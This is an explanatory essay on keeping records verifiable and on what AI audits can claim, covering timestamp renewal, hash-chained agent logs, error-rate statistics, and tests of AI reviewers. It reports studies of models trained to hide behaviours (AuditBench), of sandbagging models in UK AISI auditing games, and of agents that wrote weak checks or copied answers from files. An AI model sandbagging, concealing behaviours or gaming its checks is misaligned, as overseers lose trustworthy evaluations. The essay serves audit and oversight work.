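Signatures and hashes become less secure as people find better attacks or build faster computers. If someone breaks the method that a timestamping authority used in 2026, a forger in 2040 can write a new record and sign it with a 2026 date. Nobody can then distinguish the authority's genuine 2026 timestamps from forged ones.

The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard published in 2007 as RFC 4998, deals with this by adding new timestamps to old ones. Suppose an archive timestamps its four records in 2026 and renews the timestamp with a stronger signature method in 2032. If someone breaks the first method in 2035, the second timestamp still proves that the first existed in 2032, when only the authority could have made it. If the archive waits until 2036 or later to renew, the new timestamp proves only that the old one existed by then, when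 anyone could have forged it.

Renewing a signature takes little work because the new timestamp only has to cover the previous one, so the archive doesn't need to open the records. Replacing a weakening hash method takes much more work. The hash connects each record to its timestamp, so the archive must read every file again, calculate a new hash, combine it with the existing evidence and timestamp the result. An organisation that kept only the hashes can't do this without help from whoever has the files. A file converted to a new format no longer matches its old hash, so the archive also needs the original version.

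How urgently a record needs renewal depends on the kind of attack. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI designed two different PDF files to have the same hash under SHA-1, a method from 1995. Finding a second file to match an existing one is much harder, and nobody has done it for SHA-1. An old record by an honest author is therefore safer than one by somebody who might have prepared two versions in advance. An AI developer that stores the logs of its own safety tests could have a reason to prepare two versions, so an auditor should expect the developer to renew its records before anyone produces the first matching pair for the hash method it uses.

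### Signed photographs and certificates that expire

The C2PA standard, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches a signed record of an image's origin to the image. A camera or editing program notes what it did, for instance that it cropped a photograph or generated part of it with AI. It then adds a hash of the content and signs the record. If the picture is later changed, it no longer matches the hash. Removing the record is easy, though, and many websites do so when users upload images, so a missing record is weak evidence about whether a picture is real.

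Software checks who signed an image by looking at a certificate, in which another organisation confirms who owns the public key. Certificates expire, often within a few years, because keys can leak. Without a timestamp, someone who checks the image in 2040 cannot tell whether the owner signed it while the certificate was valid or a thief signed it later. C2PA therefore lets the signer add a trusted timestamp, so that a signature made while the certificate was valid can still count after it expires. The timestamp has its own signature and will eventually need renewal, which is unlikely to happen for a family photograph on a hard drive.

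A misleading image can also carry a valid C2PA signature. In 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could be used to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. The hashes and signatures had worked as designed, but the camera had recorded a false origin.

### Weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography

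On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are latent errors in methods that people had trusted for years. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues those standards, also remains confident in them.

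The companies' statement supports building archives so that their cryptography can be replaced quickly. Both companies had planned to move their systems to post-quantum methods over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An archive that plans to review its timestamps once a decade could miss a change like this one. The companies do not name the weakened methods, so their statement is not evidence that anyone can forge existing timestamps or that SHA-256 is weaker.

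The companies are also withholding exact discovery dates for good security reasons, but an archive needs those dates to show that it renewed its timestamps in time. If an archive renews in March 2027 and the public later learns that someone could have forged the old signatures from mid-2026, a court would have to decide whether the evidence still counts. Renewing early makes such a dispute less likely.

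Outside experts have tried to work out which methods the announcement concerns. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said in a joint statement that day that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the methods the NSA told operators to search for that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already included the larger curves and long RSA keys that it still accepts, so a new attack isn't needed to explain why they appear in the new advice.

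Archivists can renew timestamps that use 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures now without deciding who is right. If Valsorda is right, waiting could make the timestamps worthless as evidence, whereas renewing them unnecessarily only means paying for one extra timestamp. An archive first has to list which signature method each existing timestamp uses, which many organisations probably cannot do from memory.

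Choosing a post-quantum replacement also requires care. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, and HAWK is not one of NIST's finished standards. SLH-DSA, which is one, relies only on the security of hashes. Its signatures are large, but an archive already depends on hashes, so it would not have to trust any other mathematics. Printing the root in a newspaper also requires trusting only hashes.

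### Timestamping what already exists

Some people want to timestamp large existing collections before AI makes convincing forgeries too common. The Internet Archive held about 780 billion items in early 2023. Each hash takes 32 bytes, and storing the whole tree of hashes doubles that, so the total would be about 50 terabytes, or a few hundred dollars' worth of hard drives at the time. Reading the files would cost much more, since the collection exceeds 100 petabytes, and the project would probably need at least one full-time engineer.

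A new timestamp on an archived web page can prove that the page and the archive's statement of when it saved the page existed by the day of the timestamp. It cannot prove that a page dated 1995 is really that old. If a government or a dishonest employee later rewrites the collection, auditors can compare it with the earlier version.

A timestamp also limits which forgery tools a future auditor has to consider. A document that surfaces in 2045 without one could have been forged with any tool available by then. If it has a timestamp from 2026, any forger could only have used tools available by 2026, while the auditor can examine it with the methods of 2045. Van Meegeren's paintings were in a similar position by the 1960s, when he could no longer adapt them to new tests.

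Critics doubt that the benefit would be large. Few people suspect the Internet Archive of backdating pages, and its own dates already serve most purposes. Many files also change harmlessly, as when a website recompresses its old images, and the new versions no longer match the timestamped ones. The owner would have to produce the original version and show that the difference doesn't matter. These objections are stronger for public web pages, which many people copy, than for a company's internal records, which often only the company holds. Timestamping an archive also protects any forgeries already in it. If the Tate had timestamped its files in 1996, it would have given Drewe's documents the same protection as the genuine ones.

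### Publishing hashes of AI logs

An AI developer may need to prove what one of its agents did during an incident. A log the company produces a month later is weak evidence, because a language model could write a plausible replacement in minutes. Linking the log's entries makes undetected edits harder. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a program that gives each step in an AI system's work a hash that also covers the previous step's hash, so changing one entry breaks the chain from there on. Recording a step took about 22 microseconds, far less than a typical call to a model, and checking 100,000 steps took 1.2 seconds.

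Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the program detected the change every time. The trials did not cover a more serious attack, in which someone who controls the storage alters an entry and then recalculates every later hash, producing a new chain with no visible fault. Publishing the latest hash, or having an outside service timestamp it, exposes this attack because the recalculated chain no longer matches that hash. In a simple hash chain, an outside copy of the latest hash also reveals whether someone has cut off the last few entries.

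This is why some people propose that AI companies publish hashes of their logs soon after creating the logs. The shorter the delay, the less time there is to invent a false version. A single hash, called a root, can cover every log from the same period, whatever those logs contain. Companies might not want the number of hashes to reveal how much work their agents do and when, so they could publish one root at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. One root every 50 milliseconds would add up to about 55 megabytes a day, but an hourly root would probably be enough for most audits. Outsiders can also use a hash to confirm a guess about a short, predictable record, so the company should mix a secret random value into each record's hash.

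A dishonest company could still write two versions of a log, publish hashes of both and later reveal the one that suits it. To prevent this, the company would have to announce in advance that each run gets one numbered place in the sequence, and let an outside auditor check that the logging software follows this rule. The auditor would also need to start some runs independently and confirm that they appear in the log, because a hash cannot be used to detect an action that the software never recorded.

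## What can an audit that finds no errors claim?

If an auditor checks a thousand logs and finds no errors, the logs may be sound or the method may have missed errors. To say how many errors could remain, the auditor needs to know the method's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and, if it raises false alarms, its specificity.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 records and flags 40. An error rate of 4% is probably wrong, because some of the flags may be false alarms and some of the unflagged records may contain errors. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways in which a record can receive a flag:

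flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the errors that the reviewer caught, and the second is the sound records that it wrongly flagged. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, the true rate is (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.59, or 5.1%. The 1,000 records therefore contain about 51 errors. The reviewer caught about 31 of them and missed 20, and its other nine flags were false alarms.

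The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 96% instead of 99%, we would expect 40 false alarms from 1,000 sound records, and the formula would give an error rate of zero. At 95%, the formula would give a negative rate. A negative rate probably means the auditor assumed the wrong specificity for these records, although chance can also produce one when the true error rate is low.

The auditor also has to allow for chance in the sample. If the 1,000 records are a random sample from a larger archive and the auditor knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 71 errors per 1,000 records. If the auditor estimated both figures by testing the reviewer on 100 known errors and 100 sound records, the interval widens to roughly 12 to 89. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so testing the reviewer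 on more sound records would narrow the interval more than testing it on more errors.

In an East African study described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data hardly distinguish it from zero. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

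Auditors can remove false alarms by checking every flag by hand. The specificity is then effectively 100%, and the formula reduces to the confirmed error rate divided by the sensitivity. CAISI checked its cheating cases by hand but had no estimate of its sensitivity, so it could report only a lower bound.

### When the auditor finds nothing

If the auditor finds no errors, the corrected estimate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. Suppose the method catches every error and the auditor checks n records chosen at random. If a share p of all records contain errors, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the auditor checks 1,000 records and finds no errors, the upper limit is about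 0.3%.

Most methods miss some errors. The auditor finds an error in a given record only if the record has one and the method catches it, which happens with probability p × sensitivity. Veterinary scientists use the same reasoning to support a claim that a herd or country is free of a disease. In a review of these methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of detecting at least one case as

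1 − (1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ

If an audit checks n records and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 / (n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of errors the audit detects. With a sensitivity of 60%, finding no errors in 1,000 records rules out error rates above 0.5% at that confidence level. An archive of 100,000 records could still contain up to 500 errors.

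Veterinary scientists also choose in advance the lowest infection rate they want to be able to detect, called the design prevalence. An AI auditor could do the same for errors. To rule out an error rate of 1% with a method that has 60% sensitivity, the auditor would need to check about 3 / (0.01 × 0.6), or 500, records and find no errors. Choosing the rate first prevents the auditor from checking only the 50 records the budget allows and then calling the archive clean. With the same method, finding no errors in 50 records would leave an upper limit of 10% on the error rate.

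Checking every record in an archive removes the uncertainty from sampling, but the detection method can still miss errors. If the archive contains exactly three errors and the method catches each independently with 60% probability, the chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

These formulas also count each record as an independent piece of evidence, which is too generous when records come in groups. An agent that misreads a table may repeat the mistake in every record it writes that day. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction for animals from the same herd, which is to divide the number of records by

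1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of records from each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than records from different groups) to 1 (identical). For 1,000 records from 50 agent runs, 20 per run, with ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The sample is therefore equivalent to about 208 independent records, and the upper limit for a perfect method rises from 0.3% to 1.4%.

### Errors that the method cannot catch

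If an audit's sensitivity to some kind of error is zero, it will find none however common they are, so even a million clean records set no upper limit on their rate. For example, the disabled unit check in the thermoelectric project would have passed any number of wrong units. If the sensitivity is unknown, the auditor can't set a limit either, because the sensitivity might be zero.

A detector can also lack a category for a behaviour. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined rules for detecting how AI agents respond to faults. One rule checked whether an agent used a tool to re-check a result, so it could not represent what the paper calls "quiet replacement". This behaviour occurred in between 10% and 85% of the faults on which the researchers could reach a decision. An auditor who knew only how well the rule detected re-checks would have had no reason to suspect that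 it missed this behaviour.

Checks that an AI system writes for its own work need particular care. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied agents that improved programs to high scores and also wrote the checks meant to report failures once the programs were in use. In four of five domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures. Better checks could have detected these failures. Without them, a program can fail regularly for months without triggering an alarm.

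An average sensitivity can hide the same problem. A method that catches every wrong unit and no invented citations has 50% sensitivity if the two errors are equally common in the test set. Using that 50% to set one limit for both would make the result for wrong units look worse than it is, and would imply a limit on invented citations although the audit can't set one. The auditor should calculate a separate limit for each kind of error.

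### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If nobody knows how sensitive the reviewers are, two of them can check the same records separately and use the overlap to estimate it. The mathematician George Pólya described the method in the 1970s, using proofreaders as his example. Suppose the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught a share m/n₂ of the errors that the second one found. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all the errors, then

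total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ = 20 errors and another finds n₂ = 15, with m = 12 in common. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80%, so 20 should be about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 25. Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so about two remain. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives a formula for the number of errors both missed, (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m, which here is 8 × 3 / 12 = 2. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, later built a formal model that justifies the approximation.

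Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* assumes that the reviewers work independently and that each has the same chance of noticing every error. The second assumption rarely holds, because some errors are much harder to notice than others.

Suppose an archive has 80 errors. Forty are obvious, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of catching any one of them. The other 40 are subtle, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 40 errors, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 49. Together the reviewers have found about 47, so they would conclude that about two errors remain, when the real number is about 33. If neither reviewer could catch any of the subtle errors, those errors would not affect either reviewer's count or the number found by both.

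The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer focuses on arithmetic and the other on citations, few errors will be on both lists, and dividing by a small m gives a large total. With AI reviewers, the more common problem is probably that both miss the same errors, especially if they are copies of one model.

The formula can be applied to the two manual reviews of τ-bench Airline. In an appendix to their paper, Kirgis and colleagues compare the 25 tasks they found flawed with the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had flagged in 2025. Twenty tasks were on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of 25 × 24 / 20, or 30 flawed tasks out of 50. The two teams had found 29 between them, so by this estimate they both missed one.

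Kirgis and colleagues learned of the earlier review only after finishing their analysis, so neither team copied the other. But the formula counts every flag as a real error, and Kirgis and colleagues thought the four tasks flagged only by Amazon were sound. Their search was also unlikely to find graders that passed wrong answers. If the Amazon reviewers were also unlikely to find such graders, the estimate of one remaining task would not include them.

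False alarms can inflate the estimate, as happened with the AI reviewers in the same appendix. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and 29 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 40 flawed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had confirmed only 25. The method needs confirmed errors, so people should check the flags before comparing the lists.

### Measuring auditors with planted errors

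A planted error can reveal a blind spot that two reviewers share and so can't reveal themselves. A researcher inserts known flaws into copies of real records, gives the copies to an auditor who doesn't know where the flaws are, and counts how many the auditor reports.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All 11 together caught 93. The seven errors they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper had reported all its measures and exclusions. Even if the 11 had agreed closely with each other, their agreement would not have revealed these seven errors.

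Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeats found no additional errors. Using models from different companies helped much more, so an auditor with a fixed budget should probably pay for a second model before a second run of the first.

The experiment did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers also had flaws. The Rogan-Gladen formula requires a specificity, so an auditor cannot use it on this system's raw flags.

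Detection rates differ widely between systems and tests. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best of five models identified 39.1% of 713 planted errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Skepthical, a specialised system, detected about 71%, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer detected 40.7%, and two open models adapted for reviewing machine-learning papers detected at most 2.3%. Those two models did hardly any better on machine-learning papers. If a reviewer with 2% sensitivity found no errors in 1,000 papers, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 15%.

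An AI auditor can do very well on a narrower task. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026) tested whether a language model could find a planted flaw in a medical prediction model just by querying it for predictions. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs (96%), but those runs covered only 24 flawed models, three times each. The three runs on each model always agreed, so ρ = 1. With b = 3, the divisor for grouped records is 3, which leaves 24 independent results and a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The auditor missed only the smallest of the planted reversals, flaws in which a risk factor has the opposite of its proper effect. An ordinary audit script found all 24 flaws, though its designers had given it a list of established risk factors to check.

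### Audits for hidden behaviour

A behaviour is harder to find when the model has learned to conceal it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An automated judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

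With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI system write many varied text openings for the model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

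The choice of tool mattered even more for some individual behaviours. In one group of models, the investigator identified a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 with each of two other tools. Sometimes the investigator misread the evidence it had. One model had been trained to grow steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, and one tool's summaries described this, but the investigator took it for flattery. A sensitivity figure therefore applies to an auditor using a particular set of tools to look for a particular behaviour.

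All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The investigator also had ten guesses per audit, which made success easier than in practice, where a company would want to know which of the ten to act on.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

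*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a less successful exercise at UK AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their real ability on tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviours that might look suspicious. A second team, which was not told which models sandbagged, had 160 person-hours to investigate. It found one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly classified the remaining three as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

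In the first round, the investigators flagged half the sandbagging models and all the sound ones. Their method would not meet Rogan and Gladen's definition of a test, which must flag real cases more often than sound ones. The round had only five models, so bad luck could explain much of the result. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including those from a practice round, and single team of investigators are too few for any statistical guarantee.

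They also found that recovering a model's real ability was easier than detecting the sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model on that task. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so it was unreliable for detection. An auditor who mainly needs a correct score may not have to identify the sandbagging models.

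### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The upper limits depend on the accuracy of the sensitivity figure, and an auditor may be better at finding planted errors than real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI reviewer on both in *Beyond Imitation*. They used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI conference papers, one per version. The reviewer caught more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. When given papers withdrawn because of real errors, it raised the exact problem stated in the withdrawal notice in 16% of them, and a similar problem in 26%.

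Part of this gap has causes other than planted errors being easier to find. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, but Teo and colleagues designed their reviewer for machine learning. Some of the withdrawal notices were also vague. One cited "a flaw in Lemma 9", and when a review questioned Lemma 9, the AI judge did not count it as an exact match.

The judge also made mistakes on the planted errors. In a separate check, it recognised 86.8% of the reviewer's correct detections and was right on 99.9% of unmodified papers. If those rates apply to the main test, the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects a measured detection rate of 70% to about 81%. The gap between planted and real errors could therefore be larger than it appears.

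The difference greatly affects what an auditor can claim after finding no errors. With 1,000 clean records, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.4% at 70% sensitivity and 1.5% at 20%. An auditor who has sensitivity figures for both planted and real errors should normally use the lower sensitivity, or publish both limits.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones because inserting them leaves traces. People who read 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions judged that 34% did not flow naturally from the neighbouring sentences. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one narrow behaviour may change it more visibly than ordinary training would. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tests auditors on corrupted claims in AI-written research, used Claude models to insert the errors and GPT-5.6 to look for them, which reduces the risk that an auditor recognises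 its own style.

Other planted errors may be harder to find than real ones. The team that prepared UK AISI's models was trying to defeat the investigators. A model that started sandbagging by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas these models did not need to reason in writing to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that real cases could also be harder to find, for instance if a model adapted to the investigation.

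The person who plants the errors also decides how difficult they are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly caught nearly everything, so he made the errors more subtle. The score of 71 out of 100 depends on how subtle he made them. He also spread the errors evenly over his categories, while real papers may contain many of one kind and almost none of another. He considered estimating the real mix by dividing the number of errors found in each category by the share of planted ones that the systems caught. If they caught 10% of the planted errors in a category, the real total would be about ten times the number they found. This method fails for any category in which they caught no planted errors, because it would require dividing by zero.

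Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing auditors on errors that occurred naturally. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used 12 defects in the ScienceAgentBench benchmark, all confirmed by its creators. However, the researchers had found those defects through auditing, and others may remain. If an auditor finds 9 of the 12 known defects but misses eight more that nobody has noticed, its sensitivity is 45%, not 75%. Errors found in other ways, such as through a user complaint or a failed experiment, make a fairer test.

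Researchers can only plant kinds of error that someone has already thought of. Before they knew about subliminal learning, they had no reason to put a hidden preference into a list of numbers and ask auditors to find it. A planted-error test can support a claim about known kinds of error, but auditors can't use it to rule out unknown kinds in their report.

### What an audit report should state

A useful report lets the reader calculate what the audit could have missed. The table shows how an auditor might summarise an invented audit that found no errors in 1,000 AI-written research summaries chosen at random from a larger archive. The auditor had planted 50 errors of each tested kind in separate copies of the summaries.

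| Kind of error | Planted errors caught | Sensitivity | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 48 of 50 | 96% | 0.31% |
| Citation that does not support the claim | 30 of 50 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Missing information about excluded data | 0 of 50 | 0% | None |
| Hidden preference from training data | Not tested | Unknown | None |

"We found no errors" would be a true summary of this audit, but it would mislead anyone worried about excluded data. The limits in the first two rows are also calculated as if the measured sensitivities were exact. Catching 30 of 50 planted errors is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 45%, which would raise the limit for citations from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

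The report should also state how the auditor chose the records and how many the method could not examine. A log with a missing file should be counted separately, like the Virginia swabs that gave no DNA result. If 200 of the 1,000 summaries had no source data, the auditor checked the units in only 800, and the first limit rises to 0.39%. That limit applies only to summaries with source data, because the others may have a different error rate.

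Recent proposals for auditing AI systems would similarly limit what an auditor claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that a conclusion name the behaviour it covers, the conditions and the criteria. One practitioner consulted for that paper asked for explicit "out-of-scope" boundaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines several levels of assurance so that readers can see how strong a conclusion is meant to be. It also recommends that conclusions be valid only for a limited time and that a new evaluation follow any material change.

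### When a clean audit expires

A clean audit of a stored record can go out of date because a better method may reveal old errors, even though the record does not acquire new ones. A working AI system can acquire new faults after a clean audit whenever somebody updates the model, its instructions or its tools.

Meletis and colleagues describe how veterinary scientists update their confidence that a herd is disease-free, and the same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain fault, and uses a test that would detect it 95% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 5%. If each monthly update then has a 5% chance of introducing the fault, the chance that the chatbot has it rises to 30% after six months and 49% after a year, almost what it was before the audit. The auditor could set the audit to expire when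 the chance passes a level agreed in advance.

The monthly figure is usually a guess, because few developers know how often their updates introduce a particular fault. An expiry date should therefore come with a list of events that trigger a new audit sooner. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to name such triggers, such as a shift in performance, a change to the model, or evidence that a benchmark's tasks have leaked into training data. For stored records, we would add three more triggers: a new detection method with higher measured sensitivity, an error found in a similar record, and evidence that the old method was less sensitive than the auditor believed.

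*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists each piece of evidence with its date, its owner, a review date and, if needed, a fixed expiry date. Each entry also specifies the exact model, prompts, tools and data behind the result. When one of these changes, the response depends on how much the evidence relied on it. A minor change may need only a note, while a larger one may require a new test or a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. This is more practical than discarding every result after each edit to a prompt, but it relies on the entry listing the right components, since a change to an unlisted component would trigger no response.

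According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the aviation standard DO-330 is stricter and treats earlier approval as invalid after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper found no AI governance document that similarly states when its claims expire, so readers tend to treat those claims as permanent. For an AI system that could cause serious harm, the aviation rule seems the better default because it gives the developer a reason to report changes promptly.

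An outside auditor may not know that a model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the documents of companies that provide language models over the internet and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. In both cases the researchers could check, the provider had not kept to its stated notice period. Providers announced changes on a website, if at all, and the model's responses contained no sign of them. The researchers conclude that an audit result applies to the model as it was on a particular date.

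Auditors can partly guard against later changes to the model by saving a fixed set of questions and the model's answers, then asking the questions again before anyone relies on the old result. Answers normally vary somewhat, so auditors should ask each question several times during the original audit to learn how much variation to expect. A larger shift suggests that the model has changed and needs a new audit. Even if the answers look the same, the model may have changed in ways those questions don't reveal, so the expiry date should still apply.

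## What must be kept so that AI work can be checked again?

A saved set of questions and answers can help an auditor notice that a model has changed. To check a particular piece of work, the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the recording a transcript was made from, the data used to support a research claim, or the instructions an agent was given before it acted. People often delete this material before anyone suspects an error.

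### The parts of an agent run

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of an agent run into inputs, execution steps and outputs. They recommend that the log also include what the grader received, its rubric and its decision.

The inputs are the task's instructions and limits, any system prompt, and the scaffold's settings, such as the available tools. If an agent searched the web during a coding test, for example, an auditor needs the instructions to tell whether that broke the rules. Saving the instructions takes some care, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply part of the text the model receives.

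The execution steps include the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Some agents that were supposed to reproduce a published figure by running code read the answer in a text file instead, which an auditor could not tell from the final answer alone. Among failed runs, an agent that makes a small typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code may both score zero, but the second would be far more dangerous to use.

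The log should contain everything the tools returned, including material the agent didn't cite. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) had a small language model answer questions from ten retrieved passages, of which it could cite two. In one worked example, they removed each passage in turn and regenerated the answer. One cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. Their threshold labels about half the passages as influential by design, so the example doesn't show how common such mismatches are. But an auditor who had only the cited passages could miss the source of a false statement.

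The output is the work the agent submitted. Kirgis and colleagues cite research that found project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. The researchers needed the code to discover this, because a list of passes and failures would not have shown it.

The grader may receive something different from what the agent submitted. If the program that extracts the answer drops a minus sign, the grader will mark a correct answer wrong. An auditor who has only the submission could see that the mark is wrong, but not whether the extraction or the grader caused the error, or which other scores to correct.

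The rubric can affect an error rate more than the system under test does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinician's note. They had a model review 1,295 possible errors twice, once under a strict instruction and once under a lenient one, with the same evidence and settings. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. An auditor who had both results but not the instructions might conclude that the scribes had become much worse.

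Evaluators should keep the decision on every run as well as the average score. Kirgis and colleagues could recalculate the τ-bench Airline scores without the 25 flawed tasks only because they had a result for each task.

### Medical notes without the recording

An AI scribe usually uses speech recognition software to turn the conversation into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. An auditor can check the note against the transcript, but needs the recording to check the transcript.

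Early evidence of why this matters came from Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023, Whisper transcribed this roughly correctly but added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. In May, it instead added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or a health problem the speaker had never mentioned.

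To find these passages, the researchers transcribed each recording twice, since invented text tends to change between runs while the transcription of real speech stays much the same. They looked for transcripts that differed from each other and were longer than a human transcript, then confirmed 187 cases by hand. The search would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate for these recordings may be higher. It also required the recordings themselves. Many of the invented sentences were fluent, so a reader with only one transcript could easily accept them.

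By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, according to Fortune (2024). Futurism's *Emergency Room* reported that it had transcribed about seven million visits. The tool deleted the recordings, which Nabla said it did for data safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth" (Tom's Hardware).

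Nabla replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper, and that this version produced no invented text when the company tested it on the study's 187 recordings. This suggests a real improvement on those recordings. But the researchers had selected them because a different model failed on them, so they may not include the kinds of recording on which Nabla's model fails. Even for recordings like these, finding no errors in 187 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.6%. Nabla also splits each note into separate facts as a safeguard. Comparing those facts with the transcript could catch a mistake in the note, but not an invented sentence already in the transcript.

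Whisper remains widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that the model still produces sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Developers have trained other speech recognition models on Whisper's transcripts. If an auditor uses one of these models to check a Whisper transcript, it may make the same mistake as Whisper.

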